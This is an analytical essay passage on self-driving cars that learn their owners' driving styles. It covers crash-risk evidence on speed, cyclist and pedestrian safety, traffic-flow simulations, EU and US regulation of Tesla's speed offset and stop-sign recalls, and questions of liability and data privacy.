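The evidence for the slow side of the curve has turned out to be weak. Many of the slow cars in crash reports were slowing to turn or pulling out of a side road, so their speed had little to do with a preference for driving slowly. The reports also relied on rough estimates of speed, and White and Nelson showed in 1970 that errors in such estimates can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. If speed had no effect on crashes, and the true speeds and the errors in the crash reports both had a standard deviation of 10 km/h, drivers 20 km/h above or below the average would still seem 2.7 times as likely to crash as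 those at the average.

Craig Kloeden and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a 1997 study in Adelaide. They reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars before crashes in 60 km/h zones and compared them with the speeds of 604 cars passing the same places at the same time of day. The risk of a crash that injured someone roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. Slower cars had no increase in risk. Reconstructions have errors too, but this study doesn't support the idea that a car endangers people by driving at the limit in a town.

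A related claim, that people die because of differences in speed rather than speed itself, comes from comparing whole roads or regions. The economist Charles Lave found in 1985 that American states with a wider spread of speeds had more deaths, while the average speed seemed to matter little. Gary Davis replied in 2002 that this pattern can appear even if each driver's risk depends only on her own speed. Suppose that risk rises with the fourth power of speed. If half the drivers do 80 km/h and half do 120, there will be 24% more fatal crashes than if everyone does 100, although the average speed is the same. The extra crashes come from the fast half, and speeding up the slow half would cause more.

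The case for keeping up with traffic is strongest for a car that is much slower than everything around it, such as one joining a motorway at 60 km/h. It is much weaker for a car doing 110 km/h where others do 120, and it weakens further as self-driving cars become more common. One car that keeps to a limit of 110 has almost no effect on the average speed. But if half the cars did so instead of matching the traffic, the average would fall from 120 to 115, and the power model would predict about 16% fewer fatal crashes.

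The ring-road experiments support matching the flow in a jam, where the average speed is well below any limit, but they are not evidence for exceeding one.

### Cyclists and pedestrians

How closely a car passes a cyclist hardly affects the car's owner, who is protected inside it and may not notice whether the gap was one metre or two. In Melbourne, Ben Beck and colleagues (2019) fitted sensors to 60 people's bicycles and recorded 18,527 passes by motor vehicles, about 6% of which were closer than a metre.

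A self-driving car could treat cyclists better or worse than human drivers do. A person who usually leaves a metre and a half when passing will sometimes leave less, while a self-driving car could keep the same distance every time. If it always passed at one metre to save its owner a few seconds, it would routinely give cyclists a fright they now get only occasionally. A car that would otherwise do 50 km/h loses only about six seconds if it follows a cyclist at 20 km/h for ten seconds, until the other lane is clear.

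Crash statistics miss most of this harm because most close passes injure nobody. When Rachel Aldred and Sian Crosweller (2015) asked British cyclists to keep a diary for a day, they found that near misses were far more common than injuries, and that regular cyclists might have a very frightening one about once a week. Some people who are frightened often enough will stop cycling. They then no longer appear in the injury figures, so the road looks safer. An authority that judged driving styles by crashes alone could approve one that reduced crashes only by frightening cyclists into giving up.

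Pedestrians face a similar problem at crossings. Suppose two cars approach at 50 km/h and both are going to stop. One brakes at 2 m/s² and starts slowing 48 metres away. The other, whose owner prefers harder braking, brakes at 4 m/s² and starts only 24 metres away. Both stop safely, but a pedestrian who waits to see the car slow down before she crosses must wait about 1.7 seconds longer for the second one. During that time, she can't tell it from a car that isn't going to stop, which is unsettling.

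If the car fails to stop, her chance of survival depends largely on its speed. In a 2009 study of German crashes, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander estimated that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30. This is a good reason to allow less personal variation in speed on streets where people walk than on motorways, even though Elvik's power for towns is lower.

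### Is variety itself a problem?

Even if every available driving style were acceptable on its own, mixing them might still cause trouble. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) reports that traffic researchers have linked differences between human drivers to stop-and-go waves and to the drop in road capacity after a jam forms. It also predicts that adaptive cruise control will reduce these differences. Cars that copied their owners would preserve them and lose some of that benefit.

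Automation hasn't so far removed the variety in how vehicles drive. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) estimated a number describing how each vehicle drove in recorded motorway traffic. In two sets of recordings, the average was about the same for automated and human-driven vehicles, and most of the variation was between vehicles within each group.

Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, tested the effect of varied driving styles by simulating a motorway junction where every car drove itself. They gave each car its own settings, including target speed, acceleration, braking and politeness when changing lanes, and gradually increased the differences between cars. When the cars differed most, the road's maximum flow was at least 10% lower, and often more than 15% lower. The cars also changed lanes more often and accelerated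 harder.

Nearly all of this came from differences in target speed. When Le Maitre and Prorok gave every car the same target speed and varied everything else, they found no effect. That supports the middle position because it suggests that owners could choose how gently their cars brake or how readily they make room without slowing everyone else down, as long as the cars' speeds stayed close together.

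The simulation has three relevant limits. It used lane changes and acceleration as stand-ins for safety instead of counting crashes. It drew each setting at random and independently, but real drivers' habits probably go together. For example, someone who likes high speeds may also brake late. It also fixed every car's time gap at two seconds, so it did not test mixed gaps.

By the capacity formula, if half the cars in a lane keep a one-second gap and half keep a two-second gap, the lane carries 2,160 cars an hour, the same as if they all kept 1.5 seconds. Only the average gap matters, provided nobody changes lanes to fill the longer gaps.

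A mixture of driving styles can even help reduce traffic waves. Suppose an ordinary car makes each disturbance 20% larger and a calm one halves it. One calm car then nearly cancels out the effect of four ordinary ones, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 is about 1.04. About a fifth of cars would therefore have to drive calmly to keep waves from growing, though the car on the ring road calmed about 20 others by itself.

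Several full-scale simulations reviewed in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) differ on the share of cars needed. In one from 2008, adaptive cruise control shortened journeys when only 5% of cars had it, and eliminated congestion at 25%. In others, capacity barely changed whatever the share. Much depends on the assumptions about how the cars will respond. The 2008 result relied on the assumption that adaptive cruise control would make traffic more stable, but the seven car models that Gunter and colleagues tested did not do so.

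None of these simulations or road trials used cars that had each learned from a different owner. Researchers could use the personalised systems described earlier to simulate a motorway with 50 cars, each with a different driver's learned style, and then repeat the simulation with 50 identical cars. They could then compare the braking, delays and collisions among the surrounding vehicles.

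## Who sets the limits and who answers for the driving

Regulators can limit a car's driving style before its software is released or after it has caused trouble. European countries mostly act beforehand, by requiring manufacturers to get approval for driver-assistance systems and later updates. American regulators allow the software to be released without approval but can force a recall if it proves unsafe. Tesla's supervised system has been a test of both approaches. In Europe, much of the dispute has been about how far above the speed limit an owner may set the car to drive.

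### Europe argues over a percentage

European Teslas have two functions in place of the profiles that run from Sloth to Mad Max (Claims Journal, 2026). With Speed Offset, the driver can let the car exceed the legal limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's maximum speed to the flow of traffic.

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. It relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which permits exemptions for new technology that existing rules don't fit. The RDW said it had tested the system for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads, and that correct use contributes to road safety. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, adds that the authority did not rely on Tesla's data alone.

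By December, eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). An Estonian transport official said that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had accepted the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible. InsideEVs reports that Tesla defends the offset on similar grounds, saying that the driver can take over at any time.

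This defence assumes that the driver knows the limit and notices when the car breaks it. In July, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Tesla over about 400 km. The Brussels Times reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the tested stretches in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h when it did. The car often recognised a 30 sign and then displayed 50 as the limit. In The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the group compares this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, although Johanna.be otherwise found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

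None of this speeding was due to an owner's preferences. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the test used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so the car was misreading or misapplying the limit. The result still weakens the argument from driver responsibility, because a driver who trusts the display has no reason to intervene. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, nevertheless said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible".

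Tesla concluded in a study released in September that its cars do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting European approval, includes a similar analysis. Tesla randomly sampled 708 moments when its European test cars were exceeding the detected limit because the software had raised their maximum speed, then excluded the slowest cases, leaving 680. In 668 of these, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, and it never exceeded the fastest of them.

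This evidence is weaker than it looks. Tesla required only one other vehicle to be nearby. When there is only one, its speed is the median, and a car following it can't go faster for long. The sample also contains only moments when the car was already over the detected limit, so it doesn't show how often the car exceeds that limit. Tesla argues that the function corrects wrongly detected limits, but it doesn't report how many were wrong.

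On 29 September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, called on EU countries to reject both functions. Its legal objection, set out in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), is to Speed Offset. UN Regulation 171, which the EU applies to supervised systems, forbids systems from letting the driver set a default offset above the detected speed limit. Article 39 allows exemptions from such rules, but Mannes, in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*, reports ETSC's claim that Tesla never asked for one for Speed Offset. Tesla's own list of requests supports the claim. One of its five requests would let the car exceed the limit to suit surrounding traffic, but none mentions an offset set by the driver.

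ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed more on safety grounds than legal ones. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) quotes ETSC's complaint that the function lets a car use other drivers' offences to justify its own. ETSC doesn't mind if the car works out the limit from road layout and signs. But if every car matched the speed of the cars around it, the next car to arrive on a street full of speeding drivers would speed too.

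The arguments for an offset are older than Tesla's system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers at a UN meeting in September 2023 wanted drivers to decide on speed because a car may misread a sign, the situation may be ambiguous, or traffic may be moving faster. The point about misread signs is good, but a fixed percentage is a poor remedy. If the car reads 30 km/h where the limit is 50, the driver needs an extra 67% to reach the limit, but a 10% offset allows only 33 km/h. Letting the driver correct that one reading would solve the problem without raising the car's speed everywhere else.

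### The offset shrinks

Germany obtained a compromise. On 6 October its transport minister announced that Tesla had agreed to a 10% cap and that he would support rapid approval across Europe. On 3 November the RDW approved the change, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes the authority's explanation that the offset lets the car depart from the limit when safety and traffic flow require it. The offset now also resets to zero each time the car starts.

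| Posted limit | Maximum with the old 50% offset | Maximum with the new 10% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 180 km/h | 132 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 195 km/h | 143 km/h |

Later that month the RDW approved warning inattentive drivers sooner and requiring drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that drivers must now also confirm separately that they want a maximum speed above the one displayed. Such a confirmation is closer to correcting a single reading.

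ETSC still objects that the UN rule forbids a default offset of any size, and that resetting it changes little because the driver can set it again for the whole trip. The rule's wording seems to support ETSC. Tesla says it needs exemptions partly because its neural network imitates human driving and can't follow rules written for conventional software. That may be true of how the car takes a bend, but the offset is an ordinary setting that Tesla could remove.

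Tesla also argues that the system as a whole prevents crashes, and Elon Musk has said that delaying approval will lead to deaths. The company reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, but acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day. ETSC replied in a letter to ministers that independent research has found no safety benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Even if Tesla's figures are right, they are a reason to approve the system but don't justify allowing the offset.

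ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says EU countries may vote on the system at a committee meeting on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Germany supports approval and that France won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects it, the Dutch must withdraw their approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too. ETSC says it knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected.

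A vote in favour would affect more than Tesla, because EU law would then require the European Commission to start adapting the UN regulation. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee makes this decision in private. The dispute shows that authorities can quickly narrow an owner's choice of style, since the cap fell from 50% to 10% within seven months of the first approval. But the 10% cap came from a deal between one government and one company, and nobody has published a safety calculation to support it. Someone who wants public authorities to set common limits could fairly ask for a more public process.

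### America recalls a common habit

Many American drivers roll slowly through a stop sign if nobody is coming. Tesla programmed an early version of FSD to do the same. At junctions where every driver has a stop sign, the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less. Owners enabled this indirectly, by choosing either of the two bolder driving profiles out of three.

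The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, objected that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the rolling-stop feature through a software update, although it knew of no crash caused by the feature. The regulator held the software to the written rule, regardless of how people drive. It would presumably object just as much if each car had learned to roll through stop signs from its owner.

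A second recall a year later covered about 363,000 Teslas. NHTSA's concerns included cars that still didn't stop fully or responded too little to changes in the speed limit. Recalls can enforce limits on driving style, but only after cars have driven that way on public roads, and one recall may not end the behaviour.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into almost 2.9 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed lanes against the flow of traffic. Four of the crashes under investigation had injured people, according to ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe*. ETSC described the investigation as ongoing in its 2026 letter to ministers. A separate inquiry into crashes in poor visibility moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. Neither investigation is mainly about driving style, since every driving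 profile is supposed to stop at red lights.

The Mad Max profile is a clearer test of what the regulator will tolerate. Magid reports in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that federal regulators were looking into it. He had avoided Mad Max and worried that two of the other four profiles might get him a ticket. Police have so far treated speeding under supervision as the driver's offence, even when a Colorado motorist blamed his car's software. American owners can no longer set their own speed offset, while European regulators have let owners keep a smaller one.

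### What the rules say about style

UN Regulation 171 already limits several parts of a supervised car's driving style. It bans a default speed offset and caps sideways acceleration, though Tesla has asked for an exemption from that cap. The text on EUR-Lex distinguishes what a system "shall" do, which is always required, from what it "shall aim to" do, which may not always be possible or appropriate. The "shall aim to" requirements leave some room for judgement on the road, but the offset ban is a "shall" requirement.

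A learned style could get around that ban, which forbids a system to let the driver set a default offset. If an owner habitually drove 10% over the limit and the car copied him, it would reach the same speed without anyone setting an offset. A regulator would probably say this defeats the purpose of the rule, but the rule was not worded with this case in mind.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is the closest current law comes to allowing personal style within common limits, because it sets a minimum following gap. A car doing 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and the minimum falls to 1 second at about 7 km/h. A car could keep the longer gap its owner likes, but it could not copy an owner's habit of following at 0.8 seconds.

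Newer UN rules for automated driving rely less on fixed numbers. According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), a draft from January 2026 replaced detailed hardware requirements with a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. (EVXL also says the draft made the Dutch approval possible, but the RDW used Article 39, which is several years older.) A manufacturer whose cars learned from their owners would presumably have to show that every style they could learn was safe.

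Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving, so the standard is a good driver, not an average one. A car that copied a careless owner would fail, but the standard doesn't require any particular careful style. The government sought evidence on the principles in 2025 and said it aimed to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027.

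None of these rules appears to specifically cover a style that a car learns from one owner. Approval authorities examine a version of the software, but a learned style could change every week without a new version. One solution would be to have test drivers spend a month teaching a car the worst habits they can before the authority tests it. If the car still kept a safe distance and stopped at stop signs, the authority would have some assurance about the cars it doesn't test.

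### When a learned habit ends in a crash

Suppose an owner usually follows 0.8 seconds behind other vehicles and his supervised car learns to do the same. The car is travelling at 60 km/h, about 13 metres behind a van, when the van brakes at 6 m/s². Low sun dazzles the cameras and the software fails to respond. The person at the wheel takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes as hard as the van and hits it at a closing speed of 32 km/h.

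This crash happened only because the gap was too short and the software failed. The car would have stopped 5 metres short of the van if the software had braked within half a second. With a gap of 1.6 seconds, the person would have stopped the car just under 2 metres short, even without the software's help.

When two vehicles at the same speed brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time only if its driver reacts within the time gap between them. With a 0.8-second gap, the person supervising the car would have less than a second to notice that the software had failed and brake. The maker relies on that person to catch the software's mistakes, so it can't reasonably let the car learn a gap too short for them to do so.

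| | Supervised car, owner at the wheel | Supervised car, friend at the wheel | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Taught the gap and had to supervise | Taught the gap | Taught the gap |
| Friend | Not involved | Had to supervise | Not involved |
| Maker | Allowed the gap and built the software that failed | Allowed the gap and built the software that failed | The same, with no human as a backup |

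The owner bears the most responsibility when he is supervising the car. He saw every day how closely it followed and could have corrected it. Police would treat him as the driver, but civil courts may divide the blame. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible, and the driver two-thirds, for a fatal 2019 crash involving its older Autopilot system. The driver had been pressing the accelerator while reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

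The owner's responsibility also depends on how much he knew. Someone who picks a short gap from a menu has made a choice, but someone whose car learned the gap from his driving may not realise he was teaching it anything. The car could avoid this by displaying the learned gap and using it only if he approves. His approval would make him more responsible, but it wouldn't excuse a maker that offered a dangerous gap.

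The friend is in the worst position because she is legally the driver, yet she neither chose the gap nor had time to get used to it. If the owner knows about the gap, his part resembles lending out a car with a known fault. As a simple precaution, the car could return to a standard style whenever it doesn't recognise the person at the wheel.

An automated car has no supervisor, so responsibility moves towards the company. Britain's 2024 act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under an earlier act, the insurer must pay the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to fine. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice instead.

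The maker might try to blame the owner for teaching the car to follow closely. This is a weak defence, because the maker invited owners to teach the car, could easily foresee that some would follow too closely, and could have built in a minimum gap. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, also supports holding the maker liable. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

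Holding the maker liable has a drawback for owners. A company that has to pay for the harm bad habits cause will let its cars learn fewer of them, and perhaps fewer harmless habits too. But it would also have a financial reason to consider the people in the van, whose interests the owner's takeovers and preferences don't reflect. An owner who deliberately defeats a safeguard should still answer for it himself.

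### Breaking a rule for safety

Strictly obeying traffic rules can also be dangerous. A car may need to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room, or mount the pavement to let an ambulance through. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) look at speeding and mounting the pavement, and argue that automated cars should sometimes break traffic rules to reduce risk. They think current rules don't suit such cars, but reject a separate rulebook for them.

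Under one proposal, governments, with advice from the public, would define an ethical goal function, a formula that scores how well a car's behaviour serves safety and other public aims. Regions could choose different formulas and revise them over time. Manufacturers could still give their cars different driving styles within this public framework. The proposal shares the main difficulty of the weighted scores described earlier, which is that someone has to choose the weights.

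Some exceptions to traffic rules don't need a formula. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. Exceptions like this are public and apply to everyone.

The RDW's reason for the speed offset is that safety and traffic flow may require it, which is similar to the argument for breaking rules. But a driver who sets a 10% offset at the start of a trip can't know whether any situation on the way will call for it. The offset applies whether the car is passing an empty school or a lorry drifting across its lane. A car that breaks a rule for safety should do so because of what its sensors detect at that moment, and should record why. It should not learn such exceptions as habits, for example by mounting pavements routinely because its owner once did so for an ambulance.

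### Who may see the profile

A learned profile is also a record of how someone drives, and parts of it could show that the owner broke the law. Tesla's version 15 saves which speed cameras an owner has twice refused to slow down for. By contrast, the Council of the EU's text on speed-limit warning systems in new cars forbids them to keep or send data about particular speeding incidents beyond what they need to work.

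The owner should be able to see the profile, correct it and delete it before selling the car. EU data-protection law already gives people similar rights over their personal data. An insurer has a weaker claim to the profile. It could charge more for a short following gap, as Contissa and colleagues suggested for selfish crash settings, but it would need to know only that setting, not the owner's trip history.

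The driver of the van has a stronger claim than the insurer. To show that the learned gap contributed to the crash, she would need to know what gap the car was keeping, what the standard gap was and whether the owner had approved the change. The EU's liability directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but only if the evidence still exists. If the owner could erase the profile after the crash, the van driver might be unable to prove why his car was so close. The car should therefore keep a sealed copy of its settings at the time of a crash, which a court could open.
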